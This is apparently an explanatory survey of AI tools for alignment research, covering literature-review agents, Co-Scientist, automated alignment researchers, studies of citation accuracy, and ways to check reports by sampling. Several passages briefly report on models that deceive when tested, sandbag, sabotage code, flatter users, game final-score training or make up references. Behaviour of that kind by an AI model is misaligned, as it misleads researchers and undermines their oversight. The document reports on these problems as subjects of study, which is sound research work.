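# AI-generated research ideas and literature reviews in alignment work

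## What these tools do and where they enter alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. With suitable software around them, these models can also search the web, write code and run experiments, so alignment researchers have begun trying to use them to do some of the research. One motive is a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising directions than researchers to follow them. Another motive is that safety work done at a human pace may fall behind if AI systems come to do much of the work of building their successors.

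Much alignment work mixes empirical and conceptual questions. Some questions are empirical, such as whether a given training method reduces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Researchers can train one copy of a model with the method and one without, give both copies questions in which the user insists on a wrong answer, and count how often each copy gives in. Other questions are conceptual, such as what would count as evidence that a model is not deceiving us. Truthful answers on a test do not settle this, because a deceptive model that recognised the test would give them too. Before any experiment can help, someone has to work out what it means for a model to believe one thing and tell us another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that detecting deception depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to models accurately, which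 is difficult.

### The stages of a project

A researcher who takes up the sycophancy question from the beginning first surveys which training methods others have tried and how they measured the effect. The second stage is writing a short proposal that states a problem, a question, an approach and what the result would show. The third is checking whether somebody has already done the work, and the fourth is choosing between this plan and others. The fifth is carrying out the plan, which means writing code and training models or, for a conceptual question, writing down the argument and answering objections. The last is judging what the result shows, including whether a model that gives in less often on the test set will also flatter people less in ordinary use. Real projects return to earlier stages, since researchers often go back to the literature after a small pilot experiment. *Autonomous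 Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do computing research, divides the same process into ten stages, but these six are enough to show where the tools are used.

Checking and choosing ideas depend on a few concepts that are easy to confuse. Novelty is how far an idea differs from published work. People judge it by asking raters how new the idea looks or by searching for earlier work that matches it. The two methods can give different answers, and either can make an old idea look new, because a rater may not have read the relevant paper and a search may miss it. Ding and colleagues also distinguish an idea that a panel rates as new and interesting from one that testing has shown to be both new and true. Nobody can know that an idea is the second kind when a proposal is written, because its hypothesis has not yet been tested.

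Feasibility is whether a specific team has the time, data and computing power to carry out the idea. Retraining a very large model a dozen times may be routine for a big laboratory but infeasible for a doctoral student.

Research judgement, which people in the field usually call research taste, is the ability to tell which of several proposals is worth pursuing. *Research Taste*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The benchmark *IdeaTaste* (2026) defines it more broadly to include choosing what to read. It scores a model by how close the model's proposals are to what the same research communities went on to publish. Baig and colleagues instead score a model by how often it prefers the proposals that experienced safety researchers prefer. Both methods compare models with human researchers, so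 a model with better judgement than the field's could do badly on either.

The work is also easier to check at some stages of a project than at others. Ding and colleagues argue that checks are strongest in the middle, where code runs or fails and a score rises or doesn't. They are weakest at the start, where the question is what deserves study, and at the end, where the question is whether a result is real.

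### Three kinds of tool

A deep-research tool is a language-model system that plans searches, reads many sources and writes a report with citations. OpenAI released one, called deep research, in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the user types a question and gets a report in 5 to 30 minutes. Since February 2026, users have also been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust.

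*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a deep-research system into four parts. Query planning breaks the question into smaller ones. For sycophancy, these might be how researchers measure it, which training methods they have tried, and whether the gains last. The system can pursue some of these questions at the same time, but others depend on earlier answers. For example, it cannot look for known flaws in a benchmark until it knows which benchmark people use. Information acquisition covers searching, reading and filtering. Memory management keeps notes on the findings and discards those that later reading supersedes. Answer generation writes the report and attaches the sources. The system searches repeatedly, whereas ordinary retrieval searches a fixed collection once and answers from whatever comes back. Deep-research tools belong to the survey stage, but a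 researcher can also use one to check an idea's novelty by describing the idea and asking for the closest earlier work.

An ideation system is a language-model system built to propose hypotheses or research plans, usually many at once, and to rank them. The simpler ones that Ding and colleagues describe retrieve papers related to a topic, draft an idea, and rewrite it until it lies further from what those papers already claim. Google's Co-Scientist has a more elaborate scaffold, the term for the prompts, tools and steps wrapped around a model to make it do a longer task. The pseudocode in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) sets out a division of labour among several agents, each of them a language model with its own role:

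- A scientist states a research goal, and a supervisor agent hands out tasks.
- A generation agent drafts hypotheses, in one of its strategies by simulating a debate.
- A reflection agent reviews each draft.
- A ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs. Each has an Elo rating, as chess players do, which goes up with a win and down with a loss.
- An evolution agent reworks the five hypotheses at the top, and the new versions can enter the tournament in turn.
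- A meta-review agent gathers feedback from the whole process and writes an overview for the scientist.

The system proposes ideas and largely chooses among them. However, its ranking is based on the model's own comparisons, and the scientist still has to run the experiments.

An automated scientist is a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiment and writes up the result with little or no human help. The best-known example is The AI Scientist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues, presents it as a pipeline that creates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses data, drafts the manuscript and peer-reviews it, which nominally covers nearly every stage of research.

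"Little or no human help" can describe systems with very different degrees of autonomy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a scale of scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. A level 1 system retrieves literature on request. A level 3 system selects and runs its own experiments, but people fix the question and the range of experiments beforehand. Only a level 5 system would identify the important problems itself. The scale measures only human intervention, so a level 5 system could produce trivial or mistaken work while a level 3 system made an important discovery. Ding and colleagues add that the loop in which one result shapes the next attempt is mechanical if an internal score drives it, and validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, decides whether the hypothesis has to change.

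In practice the three kinds overlap. Anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot for research ideas, and Shi and colleagues treat deep research and the automated scientist as phases of one development, in which systems propose hypotheses only in the last phase.

### Where the ambition came from

Ought, a non-profit laboratory with about ten staff in 2022, built Elicit, one of the first research assistants based on language models. According to *The plan for Elicit*, the laboratory began with literature reviews. Ought's *Elicit* page gives three reasons: scholars already have a discipline for synthesising literature, researchers need to know the state of a subject before they can extend it, and they wanted help with this more than with anything else. Elicit chained about ten small tasks, such as finding papers, ranking them and summarising an abstract as an answer to the user's question.

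Ought had an alignment argument for that design. It wanted to supervise reasoning steps that a person could inspect, rather than train a model only on whether its final answer scored well. A model trained on final scores has an incentive to game them, and questions about the long term have no final outcome available to train on. Elicit has since become a public benefit corporation independent of Ought.

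In the spring of 2022, Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered between $200 and $2,000 for worked examples of tasks a model might do for alignment researchers. Suggested tasks included generating ideas for a problem, drafting a research plan from a high-level goal, finding ways a plan could fail, and reviewing the literature on a question. Ought wanted the examples partly to clarify a disagreement among researchers. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, favoured automating alignment research with sufficiently aligned AI systems, and Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, thought that getting good alignment work out of early systems mattered about as much as doing the work directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk for decades, argued that a system good enough to advance the field would be dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, and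 he likened asking for a weak, safe one to asking for "nonwet water". The main question is whether useful alignment work can be divided into pieces that a weak, safe system can handle. Ought also cautioned that if 70% of the work is easy to automate and AI cannot do the other 30%, that 30% will still limit overall progress.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and set a four-year deadline. The newsletter *AISN #14* explained that the first automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would then align a still more capable one, and so on. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

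Work on the idea continued after the team ended. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, presented prototypes it called automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose and test methods on an alignment problem. Leike is one of the researchers behind them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) presented a second prototype in August. Both groups chose problems with a measurable result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that most alignment problems are less tidy.

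### Why ideas in this field are hard to judge

Most machine-learning research studies properties that are easy to measure, so researchers can score a model on a benchmark, change the training and score it again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, observe that alignment has no safe equivalent, because the direct test would be to put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and watch what it did. Researchers therefore measure proxies, using honesty tests, signals inside the network, or "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Researchers then have to judge how much a good score on a proxy implies about alignment itself, and reasonable experts differ. Some of these judgements, such as deciding whether a safety argument is sound, are hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning that people cannot reliably check the result.

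The best available measure of a proposal's quality is the opinion of people in the field. Blind review makes that opinion more trustworthy by hiding from raters whether a human or a model wrote the idea. Measuring inter-rater agreement also helps. This is how often two raters prefer the same one of two proposals, and chance alone gives 50%. Low agreement is a bigger problem in fields where no later benchmark result will show which rater was right.

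A further difficulty is that many of the questions, such as forecasting risks from future AI (an example from Baig and colleagues), concern systems that do not exist yet. Experiments therefore have to use stand-ins. In the work of Wen and colleagues, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for an AI that is more capable than its supervisor. Anyone who rates such a proposal has to guess both whether the method will work on the stand-ins and whether they resemble the future case closely enough for the result to matter. It may take years to check the second guess. In other sciences, a failed experiment can correct a bad idea, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on this, since a developer might release a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment before anyone found the mistake.

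Much alignment research appears on forums and laboratory blogs, sometimes without a formal paper. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a benchmark of blind spots in AI monitors, a framework for testing safeguards against models that quietly underperform, and case studies of models sabotaging code. *TASTE* appeared on both that blog and LessWrong. Comments can be as substantial as posts. One of the fuller answers to Ought's call for tasks was a reader's comment on the announcement, which proposed a tool that would search past alignment writing for hidden errors. Academic search engines mostly index papers, not forum threads. Elicit's 2022 plan, for instance, described an index of 200 million abstracts and 66 million full-text papers. An idea that people argued over and dropped in a forum thread may therefore look new to a tool that searches only academic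 literature.

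## Surveying the literature with a deep-research tool

Suppose a researcher asks a deep-research tool which training methods reduce sycophancy and whether the improvement lasts. Each step in producing the report can introduce a different kind of mistake, and some kinds are much harder to spot than others.

### From a question to a cited report

Outsiders can't see how commercial tools plan their searches. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives a fuller account of the literature phase in its own AAR system. Before any AAR proposed a fix for an alignment failure, four agents running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed earlier work in parallel. The researchers called these agents librarians and gave each one a subject:

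- general methods of safety training
- methods aimed at the particular failure, with its main papers, datasets and benchmarks
- why the failure arises, and the pitfalls of the usual ways of measuring it
- recent work in neighbouring areas

A general product has to make a division like this for every new question, and a poor division leaves a gap that later steps rarely fill. If no sub-question covers whether a drop in sycophancy lasts through further training, the report probably won't mention it.

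The tool turns each sub-question into a handful of search queries. A search engine returns titles, addresses and a line or two of text, and the model uses these to pick which pages to open. The model may therefore never open a relevant forum post that has a jokey title.

The tool then reads the pages and takes notes, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The librarians wrote one entry per method, with a summary, the main insight, when the method would or wouldn't help, the training objective, and a recipe detailed enough to repeat. They read the shared survey before adding to it, which kept out duplicates, and the AARs could add entries later. During the sycophancy work, one AAR added an entry on removing a behaviour from a model without weakening its other abilities. Notes leave out details, however. If a paper found an effect only in small models and the note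 omits that restriction, a report written from the note will omit it too.

Finally, the tool drafts the report and attaches citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) distinguishes systems that produce citations while writing from systems that add them to finished text. It cites an earlier comparison that found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are right. Anthropic offers developers a feature that returns the exact source passage behind each citation, which makes checking quick. Most reports give only a link, often at the end of several sentences, so the reader has to work out how many of those sentences it covers.

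Many systems also pass text between agents, for instance from a searcher to a summariser to a writer, and the final report doesn't show which agent introduced a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to identify that agent. The researchers ran 20 questions through three open-source systems, sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question, discarded those that needed no citation, and scored each agent's remaining sentences separately. Users of a closed product can't do this because they see only the finished report.

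### General products and systems built for papers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell general products that search the open web. This helps alignment work, because they can reach forum threads and laboratory blogs as easily as journals, but it also makes the quality of the sources vary a lot. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search expert-written questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Reddit pages made up 18.2% of the URLs that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cited, compared with under 1% for the other two models.

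Systems built for searching papers use a fixed collection. The best-documented example is OpenScholar, an open-source model from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes a corpus of 45 million open-access papers and an index of short passages from their full text. The system retrieves passages relevant to a question, and a model trained for scientific synthesis uses them to write an answer with citations. It also checks its own drafts to improve their accuracy. Using passages from real papers in a known collection leaves the model much less room to make up references. Anyone can inspect the model, the index and the data. Ai2 has since built OpenScholar's methods into the report writer in its Asta research assistant, and into Deep Research Tulu, which searches in several steps.

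The OpenScholar team tested their system on a benchmark of literature questions that they had built themselves. According to Nature Asia (2026), its answers beat those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on correctness by 6.1% and those of PaperQA2, an existing tool for synthesising papers, by 5.5%. Raters also found its answers more useful than those of human experts about 50% to 70% of the time, but differences in length confound that comparison. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the system's answers averaged 1,447 or 706 words, depending on the version, against 424 for the experts, and that the researchers attributed the advantage mainly to breadth and depth of information. Experts allowed to write three times as much might have done better. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so a lead over it in 2026 is weak evidence of how a specialised system compares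 with current general ones. The team also cautions, according to Nature Asia, that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

Elicit also began with an index of papers. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Onweller and colleagues tested it, so their error rates for general products may not apply to it.

### How often the citations hold up

Dead links are the easiest failure to measure. Rao and colleagues collected the web addresses that ten models and agents gave in answer to 100 research questions, and requested each one. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy, and otherwise as hallucinated, meaning that it probably never existed.

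Google's deep-research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, hallucinated 13.3% of its web addresses, and another 5.2% were stale. For OpenAI's agent, the figures were 3.5% and 6.6%. The paper concludes that deep-research agents do worse than ordinary models with web search, with 10.7% of addresses hallucinated against 4.8%. However, Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep-research addresses, so the average mostly describes one product. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight ordinary models.

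These rates may not be lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues claim, because a real page that the archive never captured would count as hallucinated and raise the estimate. The models are also at least a generation old.

A short link checker can remove most dead links. The team wrote one in 83 lines of code and let three models call it while answering. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, benefited much less because it kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

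Even when a citation's link works, the page may not support the claim. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested this with 14 models and 130 research questions. They ran the models inside their own search agent rather than using the AI companies' finished products. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. Links worked at least 94% of the time for every commercial model, and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the specific claims only 39% to 77% of the time. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 Mini scored lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest.

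More searching made this worse. The team capped the number of tool calls, meaning single actions such as running a search, at seven different levels for two models. Four of the levels show the pattern:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model given more material mixes up which claim came from which source. If so, searches that find more of the literature also make each sentence the tool writes about it less reliable.

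Their scoring is strict, which affects how to read the table. A claim failed if the cited page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. It also judged each pair of claim and source separately, so a correct sentence that took one fact from each of two papers could fail against both. Reports based on more searching probably contain more sentences of that kind, so part of the decline may come from the scoring. The team checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. Still, the gap between the two models at 150 calls is too wide for the scoring rules alone to explain, since the same rules applied to both.

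The worst case is a reference to a work that doesn't exist. This was routine in 2023. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examined short literature reviews that ChatGPT wrote on 42 topics and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Web search has made fabrication rarer, but people now use these tools far more, and fabricated references have appeared in published work.

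*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large counts from this year. A study in *The Lancet* searched about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The other study also covered about 2.5 million papers, drawn from four collections, and estimated that 146,932 fabricated references appeared in 2025. The second total is about 36 times the first, although the collections are similar in size. The *Lancet* team counted fabrications it had found, while the other team estimated a total, and the two studies covered different mixes of fields. The evidence that fabricated references have increased since 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for how large the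 increase is.

Fields closer to alignment show the same rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A few are easy to spot, such as an article credited to John Smith and Jane Doe, but others have a plausible technical title, four plausible authors and a real venue.

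In computing education, a smaller field, researchers checked suspect references by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified fabrications at the field's largest conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. Across all the venues, the researchers confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated. Most references that fail an automatic match are therefore probably misprints or obscure works, so somebody has to look each one up before calling it fabricated.

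None of these counts shows which software produced the references, and many may come from ordinary chatbots without search. The references still matter for deep-research tools, because a tool that copies one from a published bibliography without opening the cited work can now pick up a fabrication from a peer-reviewed paper.

Coverage, the share of relevant work that a tool finds, is harder to measure because it requires a list of what the tool should have found. Published systematic reviews are one source of such lists. In an early test, *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, GPT-4 recovered 13.7% of the papers in 11 medical reviews, and Google's Bard recovered none. Those models have since been replaced, but newer evaluations focus on citation accuracy and don't establish how much the tools miss.

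*Peer-reviewed by human experts* gives some hints about the direction of the gaps. It reports specialists' assessment of a language model's review of a neuroscience question. Of the review's 62 citations, 52 went to open-access copies. The model relied on other people's syntheses instead of the original studies, and it cited the same work from different websites as if these were separate references. The bias towards free copies matters less in alignment, where most work is free to read, but the double counting matters more, because one result may exist as a preprint, a blog post, a forum post linking to it and a conference paper. A tool may present these as four pieces of evidence.

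### Asking about alignment

Much alignment work never becomes a paper, so a system like OpenScholar will miss part of it however well it searches. For example, the Shallow Review, a yearly human-led survey, has a list on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) that includes ordinary papers, an update on sandbagging investigations by the UK AI Security Institute's white-box control team, and a post by Anthropic on sandbagging-like behaviour in Claude. A general tool can reach the update and the post, but it helps to explicitly tell it to check such sources.

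The question should be narrow enough that someone could tell whether the tool has answered it. For sycophancy, it is better to ask which training methods people have tried, on which models, how they measured the effect, and whether anyone repeated the measurement after further training than to ask what is known about the topic. The request should give a date range and ask for negative results, which otherwise tend to be overshadowed by the papers that introduced a method. It should also ask for each work's title, author and date, and for the sentence in the source that supports each claim. Having these sentences speeds up checking, but the researcher still has to find each one in the source, because Rao and colleagues also found invented quotations.

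A researcher can run one search restricted to papers and preprints, and another restricted to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the research blogs of AI companies and government institutes. OpenAI's tool allows this. Separate runs stop the more numerous academic papers from crowding out the posts. They also keep each run short, which the results of Onweller and colleagues support. For forum posts, the request should include the comments, because corrections often appear only there.

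The researcher should then search again in a new session, using different words, because relevant papers may use different terms for the same topic. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) notes that some academics write "steerability" where alignment researchers write "alignment". Work on sycophancy may describe models giving in to a user's stated belief, or may refer to false presuppositions, and a paper that tests a general remedy may mention sycophancy only in its results. The new session matters because agents can favour evidence they find early or repeatedly, as they did in DeepHalluBench, a benchmark cited in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026). A second run that starts from other queries will find different evidence first.

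Using a different tool for the second search may help even more. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every tool returned relevant papers the others missed. PubMed, the standard biomedical database, found 31 that no chatbot did, and Claude found 21 that no other tool did.

To reconcile the two lists, the researcher first merges different versions of the same work, then separates the works that both searches found from those that only one found. Works found by only one search need a closer look, since some will be irrelevant and a few may not exist. Where the two reports describe the same work differently, the researcher has to check the work itself.

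The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many works both searches missed. Suppose the first search finds 24 relevant works, the second finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The second search found 15 of the first one's 24, or about 63%. If it finds works in general at that rate, its 20 works imply a total of about 32 (24 × 20 ÷ 15). The two lists together contain 29, so about three would be missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but two web searches are not. Both tend to find prominent work and miss obscure work, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. A small overlap is more informative, since it shows that neither search came close to covering the subject.

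### The Shallow Review as a human comparison

The 2025 Shallow Review, the third edition, covers technical work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. It sorts roughly 800 links into about 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links the year before. A team at the research group Arb Research gathered more than 3,000 candidates from preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post under the heading "AI", several people's regular link collections, and a year of Twitter. The team then spent about two hours on each agenda's entry, or some 140 hours for the entries alone, whereas a deep-research tool takes minutes.

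After collecting around 300 links by hand, Arb Research built software to gather more and used language models to extract details such as titles, filter out irrelevant links, assign the rest to agendas and help with formatting. It gave the models one simple task at a time and checked the results closely. The automatic filtering still had what the team calls "systematic omissions", so people rechecked a conservatively filtered list by hand and reclassified the links. The team also tried having a model build the classification from the papers themselves, but judged the results poor. Team members wrote the text, ten friends in the field read a draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best.

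Some errors still got through. AE Studio, a company that does alignment work, has its own entry, and a researcher there who had written some of the papers pointed out in the comments that the three works listed had correct links but non-existent titles. The titles sounded like the company's research. The entry also listed a critique that did not seem to exist, and its link was a leftover placeholder. Language models had both extracted the titles and done the formatting, and either step could have caused the errors. A link checker would have caught the placeholder but not the three wrong titles.

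The review can also be used to test a deep-research tool's coverage. A researcher can ask the tool about one of the review's headings, such as sandbagging, and count how many of the nine works listed there it finds. The tool must not open the review itself, since it could then copy the list. Missing a central work is a clear failure, but an extra paper may be a good find, because the team warns that a paper's absence from the review is not strong evidence against its relevance. Some topics are split across headings, so a researcher needs to check more than one. For example, the review lists a paper on training models to resist sycophancy under methods applied after pretraining, and a sycophancy benchmark under miscellaneous evaluations.

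### Whether a survey improves the research after it

An accurate survey can still make no difference to the work that follows. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* includes a small ablation that tests this by removing one part of the AAR system at a time and rerunning it. The task was to reduce sycophancy in a small open model, and the researchers compared the best score among the first 150 methods in each run. A method's score is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes, combined across several benchmarks.

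In two runs without internet access, the AARs closed 29.4% of the gap with a literature survey that a few of the system's agents had prepared beforehand, and 20.7% without it. Taken alone, this suggests that the survey added almost nine percentage points.

The other runs make that hard to believe. The complete system, with both the survey and the internet, closed only 23.3%, about six points less than the version with the survey but no internet. Chance is the simpler explanation, though web access could conceivably distract an AAR. Each condition ran once, and the researchers report that repeat runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions. They call the result suggestive, which may overstate it.

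There is also reason to expect a small effect on this topic, because the sycophancy literature is well known and the model behind the AARs had presumably learned much of it in training. A written survey should help more with recent or obscure work, though no one has tested this. A shared survey could also do harm by steering every agent towards the same popular approach. In the study's main runs, 98% of the methods that AARs proposed for sycophancy built on a single earlier idea, although the researchers did not test whether the shared survey had caused this.

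### Checking a review by sampling

Checking a random sample of claims gives a usable estimate of how much to trust the report. Reading every source would defeat the purpose of the tool. Suppose the report contains 120 claims with citations. The researcher numbers them, uses a random-number generator to pick 30, and checks each one against its source. A claim passes only if a passage in the source supports it as worded, with the same numbers and restrictions. Choosing the 30 by eye would bias the sample, since people tend to pick claims that look odd or are easy to check.

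Suppose all 30 claims pass. If a share $p$ of the report's claims is wrong, the chance of drawing 30 good ones is about $(1-p)^{30}$. With 10% of claims wrong, that chance is about 4%, so the researcher can conclude that the error rate is probably below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives nearly the same limit. However, if 5% of claims were wrong, or six of the 120, all 30 would still pass about one time in five. Lowering the limit to 3% would take 100 checks.

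If three of the 30 fail, the best single estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the plausible range is about 2% to 27%. If the true rate were 2%, three or more failures would occur only about one time in forty, and if it were 27%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The whole report would then plausibly contain between 3 and 32 wrong claims, so a researcher who intends to rely on it should check the remaining claims.

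Checking ten randomly chosen claims is usually enough to catch a really bad report. If the sources support 77% of the claims, the best rate that Onweller and colleagues measured, all ten will pass only about 7% of the time. It makes sense to check ten first and continue to 30 only if they all pass.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, because one misread paper can introduce errors into every sentence that cites it. When a claim fails, the researcher should check the other claims that rest on the same source. The second search is needed to find missing papers, which a sample of claims cannot reveal. Sampling also treats all claims as equally important. If a planned experiment depends on one reported result, such as a training method that worked on a model of similar size, the researcher should read that paper in full whatever the sample shows.

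## Generating research proposals

A researcher who knows what others have tried against sycophancy can then propose something they haven't. Any chatbot can generate ten ideas within a minute, but most will probably be versions of the best-known remedy. Ideation systems add steps around the same kind of model to try to get better ideas. Their designers choose which question the model answers, which papers it reads first, how many ideas it generates, how to rank them, and whether to revise the top ones.

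### What each choice buys

The seed question determines how much room the model has to develop its own ideas. "How can we reduce sycophancy?" tends to get a textbook answer. A question about a specific puzzle, such as why a model that resists pressure on factual questions still praises bad essays, leads the model towards work that may not have been done yet. But if the question is so detailed that it contains the answer, the model only restates that answer as a proposal.

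Papers in the prompt give the model recent results that it didn't learn in training, and they also influence the ideas it proposes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compares 35 research agents and describes a shift from pasting retrieved papers into the prompt towards selecting and arranging them. The Chain of Ideas system puts papers in the order in which a field developed, which encourages the model to propose the next step. MOOSE-Chem pairs a research problem with papers that nobody had linked to it, in the hope of an unexpected combination.

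The benefit of generating more drafts depends on how well the system ranks them. Suppose the quality of drafts on one question follows a normal distribution, and the ranker's scores have correlation $\rho$ with true quality. If the system generates $N$ independent drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, that draft will on average be $\rho \times e_N$ standard deviations better than a typical draft, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

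| Drafts | Gain with a weak ranker ($\rho = 0.2$) | Gain with a fair ranker ($\rho = 0.5$) | Gain with a perfect ranker ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| 80 | 0.49 | 1.21 | 2.43 |

Picking the best of eighty drafts with a weak ranker works about as well as picking the best of four with a fair one. Extra drafts help less if most of them repeat the same idea in different words, because there is less variation among them.

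Some systems rank ideas by having several agents debate them. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes VirSci, in which a team of brainstorming agents, critics and judges debates in rounds, and an earlier framework in which competing agents attack each proposal before a neutral referee decides. VirSci's developers report that it produces more novel ideas than a single agent. However, Ding and colleagues point out that debates, tournaments and reviewer agents usually consist of one model grading another's output. Adding agents helps only if it makes the grading more accurate.

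Revision works best when it responds to something new. Li and Chen traced eight real projects using their authors' annotations or papers. In each, the decisive change affected one part of the idea and followed from a particular result or paper. One group, for instance, wanted a model to turn tables into text after seeing only a few hundred examples. The model learned to copy words from the table but not to write fluently, so the group kept the copying mechanism and replaced the rest with a pretrained language model.

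Many ideation systems revise proposals without running any experiments, and a model can nearly always make a proposal read better. Li and Chen tested how this affects ranking, using 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained a version that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of those ten rewrites may be better, but the text alone isn't enough to tell.

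### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist combines all of these steps. Gottweis and Natarajan announced the system, then built with Gemini 2.0, in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (February 2025). A paper on it appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system of agents that draft, review, rank and rewrite hypotheses in a loop. Unless the scientist specifies otherwise, the agents look for hypotheses that are plausible, new, testable and safe. The scientist can also add constraints, preferences or ideas. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system avoid spending all its effort on one cluster, and a meta-review agent passes lessons from debates back to the other agents. According to the paper, most of the computing power goes into checking hypotheses against papers and scientific databases.

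Google's *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* also reports ablations on the agents. Giving the reviewing agent a search tool stopped it from accepting hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. Having the ranking agent simulate a scientific debate improved the rankings and reduced positional bias, the tendency to favour an idea because of where it appears in the prompt. Rewriting by the evolution agent raised quality substantially.

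The researchers then examined whether quality improves as the system runs longer. They divided each of 203 runs, mostly on biomedical goals, into ten equal periods and recorded the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses from each. Under the usual Elo formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their head-to-head comparisons. Ratings rose throughout, with no sign of levelling off.

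This evidence is weaker than it looks because the ratings come from the system's own ranking agent, and the evolution agent rewrites the hypotheses that the ranking agent rated highly. Ratings would therefore tend to rise even if the ranking agent judged hypotheses poorly. The paper cautions that Elo is not based on independent ground truth.

Human experts gave a more modest verdict. Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult research goals and, for 11 of them, blindly ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary models. Co-Scientist got the best average rank, 2.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst), but random ranking would average 2.5. The experts also gave its ideas the highest scores of the four for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). These results, from only 11 goals, suggest a small advantage at most. The models in the comparison date from late 2024 and early 2025. In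 the automated comparison, newer reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 were competitive while using far less computing, so the scaffold's advantage may shrink as the underlying models improve, though the paper argues that the scaffold would benefit from better models too.
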